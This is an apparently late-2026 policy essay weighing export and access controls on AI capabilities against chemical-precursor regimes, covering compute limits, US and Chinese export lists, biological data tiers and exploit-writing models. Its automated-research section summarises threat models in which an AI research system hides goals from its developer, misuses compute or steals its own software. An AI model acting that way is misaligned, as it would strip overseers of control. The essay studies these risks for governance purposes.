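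People with a private copy of a model's weights can connect the model to their own tools, except for tools whose suppliers have their own checks. A laboratory supplier that vets its customers will still vet those whose instructions came from an open-weight model, but this is again a control on physical goods.

### Controls on computing power

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles a controlled chemical. Factories make and ship them in countable numbers, and large projects need many of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these properties to build a "pause button" that could stop very large training runs worldwide. Governments would register chips and license their buyers. Limits built into the hardware could prevent a group of chips from exceeding an approved amount of training.

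The proposal measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations. It mentions a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for monitoring a group of chips. A group running at that speed would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours, so inspectors who visited once a month could easily miss it, which is a reason to build automatic limits into the chips.

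Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on computing power to a limit on tested capabilities, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. But a limit on computing power doesn't distinguish one capability from another, since a model for designing medicines and a model for designing attacks can use the same number of operations. Computing power is a very early ingredient of nearly every AI capability, much as crude oil is the ultimate source of many chemical precursors. It's still easier to control than crude oil because few companies can make the most advanced chips.

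The comparison with chemicals also weakens over time. A chip isn't used up in a training run and can be reused in the next. Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so a fixed ceiling on computing power gradually allows more capable models. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the ceiling, using capability tests to see how much less computing power the same performance now requires.

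Companies can also use chips, the physical ingredient of AI, without importing them, by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule in November to stop buyers from getting around chip export controls in this way. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

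### The American list of 2025

The United States put model weights on an export control list in January 2025, as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send them to most countries, with exceptions for firms based in the United States or a close ally.

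The entry exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The second exemption worked as a test for substitutes, so each stronger open-weight release could take closed models off the list, regardless of what the closed models could do.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the framework. There is therefore no record of licences granted or refused under the entry, and nobody can say how well it would have worked. It would not have targeted any particular skill anyway, because the number of operations describes a whole model.

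### The Chinese draft of 2026

China's proposal comes much closer to a list of capabilities. In October 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce (2026) asked for comments on adding 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, including 23 in AI. China would ban exports of "prohibited" technologies and require a licence for "restricted" ones. *China's "AI ban" shakes the world* (Rong, 2026) gives many of the technical thresholds. The table shows some of the main entries.

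| Technology | What brings it onto the list | Proposed status |
|---|---|---|
| Generating and altering malicious code with AI | The skill itself | Prohibited |
| Finding software flaws with help from AI | The skill itself | Restricted |
| Models trained on China's "core data" | The data | Prohibited |
| Models trained on China's "important data" | The data | Restricted |
| Core technology of leading models | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten | Restricted |
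| Advanced agents | Tests of planning, teamwork or tool use | Restricted |
| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Performance and intended use | Prohibited |

The first two entries follow the logic of the chemical schedules. Malicious code has few lawful uses, so China would prohibit exports of the technology for generating it. Defenders need to find flaws, so exports of the technology for finding them would only require a licence. The last entry adds a test of purpose, but it is meant to protect systems built for the Chinese state rather than to stop foreign misuse.

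The agent thresholds are the closest thing yet to an official definition of an upstream capability. A planning technology qualifies if it can divide a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the job and 90% success on the subtasks. A second threshold is at least 60 agents working together at once, and a third is an agent choosing correctly among at least 200 outside tools, both with accuracy conditions of their own.

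These numbers are precise but probably won't stay meaningful for long. An agent that succeeds at 90% of subtasks completes a chain of 20 only about 12% of the time, if the subtasks are independent and it can't retry, which is a low standard for the best current agents. The top-ten test won't go out of date in this way, because ten models will always meet it. However, it measures how a model ranks against its competitors rather than how dangerous it is, so a model could fall to eleventh place and no longer meet it without becoming any safer.

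The draft's exemptions are broad. They cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Rong notes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but is exempt because its developer has published the weights. Ernie 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion parameters, is not exempt. The ministry plans to grant automatic licences for future open-source releases, according to its answers to reporters, published by CCTV News (2026). The controls would also not apply when foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface.

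The ministry says one aim is to keep tools for cyberattacks away from hostile groups. The exemptions do little for that aim, since a foreign attacker could still use a Chinese model that finds software flaws, either by sending requests to a server or by downloading published weights. The exemptions make more sense if the purpose is to keep foreign companies from acquiring the technology and building on it. Rong connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, China ordered the parties to cancel the sale.

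While the draft is pending, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology, license it for use abroad or pass it to foreign owners. They must state the technology's recipient, destination, purpose and value. The paperwork resembles that for a precursor shipment, and it covers contracts, which are easier to find than files. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an account linked to Chinese state media, reports in *What is the "Chinese AI ban" about?* that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and gone on to open-source releases and foreign licensing. So the measure has so far supplied information without stopping these exports.

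### Earlier comparisons with chemical controls

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) study the Chemical Weapons Convention alongside nuclear, biological and export control agreements, and conclude that inspection powers are essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors revealed it. They also warn that agreements must adapt as technology changes, and that states will resist inspections that expose commercial or military secrets.

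Those lessons concern institutions and don't settle what an AI inspector would inspect. An OPCW inspector can take a sample from a tank. An AI inspector could test a hosted model, but would struggle to show that no copy with fewer safeguards was running elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues recognise this gap and call for more research on verification methods.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also name the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, along with nuclear controls and an export control arrangement. They address the inspector's problem by monitoring chips. Chips have locations, serial numbers and owners, so monitoring them restores much of the ability to track AI that is lost through copying. But it doesn't separate harmful skills from harmless ones, which an upstream list is meant to do.

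*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) recommends that AI researchers borrow practices from fields with more experience of research that people could misuse, such as computer security. Encryption, one of that field's basic tools, resembles model weights more closely than a chemical does, because it is also software that anyone can copy. Criminals and banks use the same encryption methods. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, but PGP, an encryption program released in 1991, still spread around the world within a few years. In 1995, supporters printed its source code as a book, because the export rules didn't cover books. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

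Encryption also raised a legal problem that chemicals don't. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the constitutional right to free speech protects source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include speech protections in case they are.

Published weights closely resemble cryptographic software, and the history of export controls on cryptography suggests that controls on weights would fail for the same reasons. The resemblance is weaker for the most capable models. The encryption program PGP ran on a home computer, so users didn't depend on its author once they had a copy. The strongest AI models need large numbers of expensive chips, and most people use them through a company that can refuse access.

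## Four AI capabilities judged by the criteria

A gate on a capability is justified only if that capability meets all the conditions. Biological design, software exploitation, automated AI research and general programming meet them to very different degrees, so they need different controls.

The table rates these capabilities on five tests. Proximity covers both how much the capability eases the binding step and how few steps remain after it. Substitution is how easily a misuser could replace the capability. The second column gives the rating that would most favour a gate. Timely updating, the fourth premise, isn't in the table because it depends mostly on who keeps the list.

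| Test | Favours a gate | Biological design models of high concern | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Automated AI research | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | High | Medium: laboratory work remains | High: models complete simulated attacks | Medium: it speeds up many harms but completes none | Low: it is remote from any particular harm |
| Legitimate use | Low | Medium: vaccine and drug research | High: defenders need the same skill | Medium: few developers, large benefits | High: nearly every industry |
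| Substitution | Low | Medium: old data are public, new data need not be | Medium: rivals and open-weight models are not far behind | Medium: rivals have similar models, but large projects need many chips | High: many models write good code |
| Lead time | High | High: developers usually choose the purpose before training | Low: the simulated attacks already succeed | Low: Anthropic says it has met its threshold | Low: models already have the skill |
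| Separability | High | High: separate models and datasets | Medium: filters can separate some uses | Medium: developers can monitor their own research systems | Low: it is part of most other technical skills |

### Why adding up the ratings would mislead

Suppose a regulator gives two points for each rating that favours a gate, one for each medium rating and none for the rest. Biological design models score seven out of ten, software exploitation and automated AI research score four each, and programming scores zero. Software exploitation and automated AI research reach the same score for different reasons. Exploitation is very close to the harm, but defenders need it and no lead time remains, while AI research is rated medium on almost every criterion. A regulator who applied the same control to both because their scores match would probably choose the wrong control for one of them.

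A total score can also hide a decisive weakness. A capability with the top rating on four tests scores eight even if gating it would prevent almost no misuse because misusers can download an equally good substitute.

Multiplying the factors works better. Suppose 60% of the expected harm depends on a capability, half of the misusers have no good substitute, and the safeguard stops 80% of those who lack one. The safeguard then prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24% of the harm. If every misuser has a good substitute, it prevents none. The burden on lawful users is not one of the factors, because it should be weighed against the harm prevented.

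*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining a risk score and a benefit score into a single score for biological AI models. Reviewers would raise the risk score for more dangerous capabilities, more sensitive training data and more open release. They would also consider whether the model is likely to surpass those already available. If they only added up these points, a model could score as high risk even though anyone could already download a better one. Hanke and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including qualitative judgements and using the result to choose safeguards. Reviewers could avoid more of it by comparing the model with existing ones before scoring anything else.

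Failing a test usually rules out only some controls. For example, once the lead time has run out, it is too late for an early restriction, but a developer can still restrict the finished capability.

### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from data such as protein and DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them for tasks such as designing antibodies and predicting how a virus might change. These predictions help vaccine makers prepare for new variants, but they could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

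In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues list the capabilities they think developers and governments should test for. They started from 13 outcomes that US policy already treats as warning signs in laboratory research, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and named AI capabilities that could contribute to each. They would begin with the capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, because a toxin or a disease that doesn't spread can do only limited damage.

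Pannu and colleagues advise against building the tests around a list of named pathogens. Such lists are easy to follow, but they adapt poorly to new technology and can give a false sense of security. Drafters of the chemical treaties faced a similar choice between naming single substances and describing families of chemicals. Pannu and colleagues would still use pathogen lists to control access to the organisms themselves.

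Only some of these models raise serious concern. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools by the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The assessors rated 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. About half received neither rating. However, few models have safeguards against misuse. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any.

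Turning a computer design into a weapon still requires laboratory work. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, early studies found that AI helps substantially with computational biology but does not yet help novices much with hands-on laboratory work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with PhD biologists. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical tasks, but they had mixed results on tasks requiring biological creativity and could not carry out the whole process.

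A novice is probably limited by the laboratory work, so a better design would help little. The design itself may be the main obstacle for an expert team with its own laboratory. Biological design models are therefore most dangerous when skilled people use them, and a control that stops only amateurs misses much of the risk.

#### Controlling the data

Data is often the scarce input for a biological model. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 to train on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. They think data may also be a strong bottleneck for harmful capabilities, but they aren't sure.

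If they are right, new datasets are good candidates for restriction, since few laboratories can produce them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new biological data into five tiers.

| Tier | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None |
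| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with logs |
| 2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Dangerous traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | How such traits become stronger in viruses likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

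At the two highest tiers, researchers would run their programs in a secure environment and take away only results that someone had checked. Some health researchers already work with patient records this way. An independent board would write the rules, which would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post such data where downloads are untraceable.

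*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, 2026) applies the same idea to finished models. It proposes four risk levels. Anyone could download a model at the lowest level, but downloading one at the highest would require a specific project that needs it. The conditions drop by one level if the developer hosts the model on its own servers and supervises its use. For example, anyone could use a second-level model through a hosted service, but only identified users with a legitimate affiliation could download it.

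#### Reviewing models before training

The developers of many biological models choose a purpose before they start, whereas a general-purpose model can acquire skills that its developer did not intend. Hanke and colleagues therefore propose a review before training. The review would apply if developers could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous capability or planned to use data from tiers 1 to 4. A funder could begin the review when it received a grant application, which would give much more notice than testing a finished model.

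The weak point is that, in a university, the lead researcher would have to flag the project for review, even though a review could delay the work or put its funding at risk. Reviewers may also disagree about what someone could reasonably expect. Hanke and colleagues suggest using at least two independent reviewers and keeping an anonymous register of past decisions, so that similar projects get similar treatment.

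Biological models may also become harder to treat separately from general-purpose ones. RAND tested how well seven leading general-purpose agents could choose suitable biological tools, and studied how the agents used two of the tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites this work as evidence that agents can already handle the initial steps of choosing and operating these tools. The forum, an industry body, warns that an agent and a tool together may have dangerous abilities that don't show up when developers test each alone.

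The lightest control this evidence supports is to review the few high-concern models before training and require identity checks and logs for new data in the upper tiers. Most biological data and models should stay open.

The most serious objection to data access controls is that they could cause delays in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the tiers would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, but nobody knows at the start how significant an outbreak will become. The exemption could save time by beginning as soon as a health agency reports an unexplained cluster of cases, but any data released during a false alarm would stay public.

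Access may also be unequal. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that checks of legitimacy tend to favour scientists at established, well-funded institutions. A hosted service can help smaller laboratories by supplying computing power and making a model easier to use, but only if those laboratories can pass the checks.

The ratings depend on Bloomfield and colleagues' explicit assumption that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous trait to learn about that trait. They acknowledge that several models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses survive and spread. If researchers trained matched models with and without the restricted data and found little difference in ability, the substitution rating would rise to high. Restricting the data would then achieve little, and the controls would have to move to the models or the laboratory.

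### Finding and exploiting software flaws

An attacker who wants to break into a system through an unknown flaw has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Models have made unequal progress on these two tasks, and defenders need one more than the other, so it makes sense to rate them separately.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and judged its hacking capabilities too dangerous for general release. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave the model to a few major technology companies so that they could secure their software first.

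Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was such a large advance. It combines about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

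The advance in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations that took part in Glasswing, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

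#### Which stage holds attackers back

By spring 2026, AI could already find many flaws, but earlier models could rarely write an exploit that used a flaw to let an attacker run any code they wanted. Writing the exploit was therefore closer to being the step that limited attackers. Restricting access to that capability would withhold what attackers most lacked and leave defenders free to search for flaws.

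But an engineer who has found a possible flaw can use an exploit to confirm that it is real. Suppose each report takes two hours to check and half of the reports are false alarms. Engineers then spend 400 hours checking 200 reports to confirm 100 real flaws. If an exploit-writing model cuts false alarms to a tenth of the reports, confirming the same 100 flaws takes about 222 hours. Two Glasswing partners also used the model to see which minor flaws an attacker could combine into a serious one. A gate on exploits therefore slows defenders down, though much less than a gate on finding flaws would.

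People may also be the bottleneck. In May 2026, early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 told Axios that the models needed people to direct them and check their results (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*). But OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra can find flaws and build working attacks without a person guiding each step.

Little lead time remains in any case. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that the newest models then exceeded even the faster trend. An eightfold gap would take 24 months to close at the first rate and 14 at the second. But Mythos Preview has already completed both of the institute's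 simulated attacks, so a gate on these skills would now guard against a capability that is already largely developed.

#### How Fable 5 divides access

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with a filter that passes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

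An Anthropic manager told Fortune that the company released its first Mythos model to the public because it had become more confident in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards and found no universal method. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic set the filters cautiously, so they also catch harmless requests, but fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. The share is probably much higher for security engineers, because the average includes people who never ask about security.

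Passing a request to a weaker model disrupts lawful users less than refusing it, but it also helps attackers more. On one set of complete cyber tasks cited by Epoch AI, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 16.6%. If real attacks succeeded at the same rates and Opus 4.8 answered every request, the switch would cut an attacker's success rate by 55%, and by more if Opus 4.8 refused some requests. When the two models are about equally good at a task, switching does little harm to lawful users but also does little to stop an attacker.

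#### Whether the gate is still worthwhile

A month after the April announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that early fears about Mythos looked exaggerated. But most potential attackers had no access to the model, so the lack of a disaster that month was weak evidence that it was safe to release.

The more serious objection is that attackers can get similar skills elsewhere. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes a June warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that its cybersecurity agencies no longer think it possible to keep these capabilities from malicious people. Epoch AI also reports that AISLE, a startup, claims even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate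 Mythos Preview.

Recognising a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it in a large program, and writing an exploit for it is harder still. Uren's argument is therefore stronger for flaw-finding than for exploits. Even for exploits, Epoch AI's central estimates put Mythos Preview only about four months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so a company that acts alone can delay wider access by a few months at most.

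Those months are useful if defenders use them to repair their software. The lightest control that fits the evidence is to leave flaw-finding widely available, with logging, and to give full exploit-writing ability only to vetted defenders. Others could use a weaker model for exploit work. This is narrower than restricting all advanced cybersecurity work and would spare many engineers whom broad filters inconvenience.

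If an open-weight model matched the best restricted model on new, difficult exploit tests, the access limits should end. They would then restrict only people who obeyed them, and defenders would need the full capability as quickly as possible. Epoch AI's review shows why the tests have to be difficult. Some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview because both scored near the maximum on older tests, or because the testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

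### Automated AI research

AI research contributes to nearly every other AI capability, so faster research could bring forward many harms at once. It could also bring forward medicines, better software and methods for making AI safer.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries and describes two thresholds. A developer reaches the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its research output more than losing half of its software engineers and researchers. AI reaches the second when agents can improve quickly, for instance within a year, to the point where they could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do this with help from only a handful of people and less than a hundred times the computing power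 that leading developers use for training.

The paper recommends two safeguards for each threshold. By the first, developers should:

- understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even if AI does most of the work;
- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

By the second, they should:

- quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research;
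- protect their software against theft by outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves.

These safeguards resemble the record-keeping, reporting and security duties of chemical firms more than a ban on an ingredient, because none of them withholds research ability from a model. Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The first threshold would be hard to use as a trigger, because testing it directly would mean dismissing half of a company's engineers, which no company will do. Developers can instead track how much code AI writes, how long a task it can complete, and how helpful staff find it.

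According to the paper, most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A developer that waited for this warning and began preparing when the paper came out in 2025 would be ready in 2027 at the earliest. That would have been too late, because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

#### The condition that a capability list would miss

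Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces ways humans could lose control of an AI system that does AI research. The map covers only harm that the system carries out itself, not, for example, misuse by an employee. It applies when the developer uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and the system hides goals that conflict with the developer's. The danger is that such a system could pass its goals on to its successors.

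Leading developers already use AI for much of their research, and their models are becoming more capable. The remaining condition, hiding its goals, is a tendency of a system rather than a capability, so a list of capabilities wouldn't distinguish a system that does this from one that is equally good at research but doesn't. Apollo Research acknowledges that hidden goals are hard to detect. Requiring close monitoring of every capable research system therefore makes more sense than waiting for proof that a particular one is dangerous.

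#### Whether a skill behind many harms deserves earlier control

Contributing to many harms isn't enough to justify gating a skill earlier. Suppose there are five equally serious and equally likely harms. A gate that cuts one of them by half prevents as much harm as a gate that cuts all five by a tenth, but the broader gate will usually burden many more lawful users.

Automated AI research also speeds up the arrival of other capabilities, which leaves less time for the controls on them to work. This is a strong reason to control it earlier, but the benefit comes from knowing that research is speeding up and having time to respond. Reporting can provide much of that benefit without denying anyone the capability.

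Research on the most advanced models is also easier to control than the breadth of AI research suggests, because it takes large numbers of chips. Few companies have that many, and those companies can log what their own agents do with them. A university that uses a coding assistant to train a small model does not need this oversight.

Anthropic also limits what its customers can do with Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, the model gives degraded answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI and does not answer requests about distillation (training one model on the output of another). These limits may make it harder for others to catch up, but they don't address the main risks that Clymer and colleagues or Apollo Research describe, which arise inside the developer's own systems. The limits also protect Anthropic's commercial position, so outsiders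 have reason to ask for evidence that they improve safety.

For now, the evidence supports monitoring computing power inside companies and reporting major advances to governments, beginning before either threshold is reached. One objection to stronger measures is that a developer that slows its research alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Another is that it would also slow any safety research that relies on the same agents. These objections apply much less to monitoring and reporting, which take little research time.

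Evidence about what limits AI progress could change this rating. Clymer and colleagues note that AI may never reach their second threshold if better software alone can't produce rapid, cheap improvement. If progress slowed whenever developers stopped adding chips, controls on computing power would be enough to manage its pace. If models kept improving rapidly on a fixed supply of chips, reports would soon be out of date, and governments would have a strong reason to require approval before a developer let its agents carry out research with little supervision.

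### General programming

Programming is like a bulk industrial chemical. Sulphuric acid is on the drug convention's list because traffickers need it, but factories use so much of it that no government would try to keep it from everyone else. Programming is necessary for AI research, for most cyberattacks and for building biological models, so a "but for" test would select it for restriction. But banks, hospitals and power grids also depend on it, and almost nobody would want to restrict it.

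Suppose a gate costs 50 million people $100 a year each, or $5 billion in total. Misusers switch to an open-weight model that works 90% as well, so the gate cuts their success by 10%. If each catastrophe costs $10 billion, the gate saves $1 billion for every one that would otherwise happen, so it is worthwhile only if there would otherwise be more than five a year. These numbers are invented, and the real cost of restricting programming would probably be much higher.

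Governments ask traders in sulphuric acid to report suspicious orders, but they don't ask most buyers to prove that they are harmless. An AI company can likewise let anyone use its models to write programs, while forbidding harmful purposes in its terms of use and investigating unusual patterns. The evidence doesn't support restricting access to the programming capability beyond these measures.

Leaving programming ungated weakens other gates. Righetti and colleagues conclude that coding agents are making it easier for people to build harmful biological models and to undo safeguards that rely on leaving out data. As models get better at programming, restrictions that work because few people can write the necessary software will gradually stop working.

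Restricting programming would be a needlessly disruptive way to solve this, because more specific controls are available closer to the harm. A program can't make a biological weapon by itself. Companies that manufacture DNA to order can check who their customers are and what they want to make, however good the customers' software is. According to NTI, a bill before the US Congress would require these checks, although analysts doubt that its method of matching orders against known sequences will be enough as AI produces new designs.

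The case for leaving programming open would weaken if experiments showed that better general programming ability in models got novices through most of a harmful project, and that nobody could control a narrower skill or a physical step instead. The experiments would have to compare people using the newest models with people using the best freely available ones. If only the group with the newest models succeeded, developers would have a reason to hold back the next model until they found a more specific safeguard.
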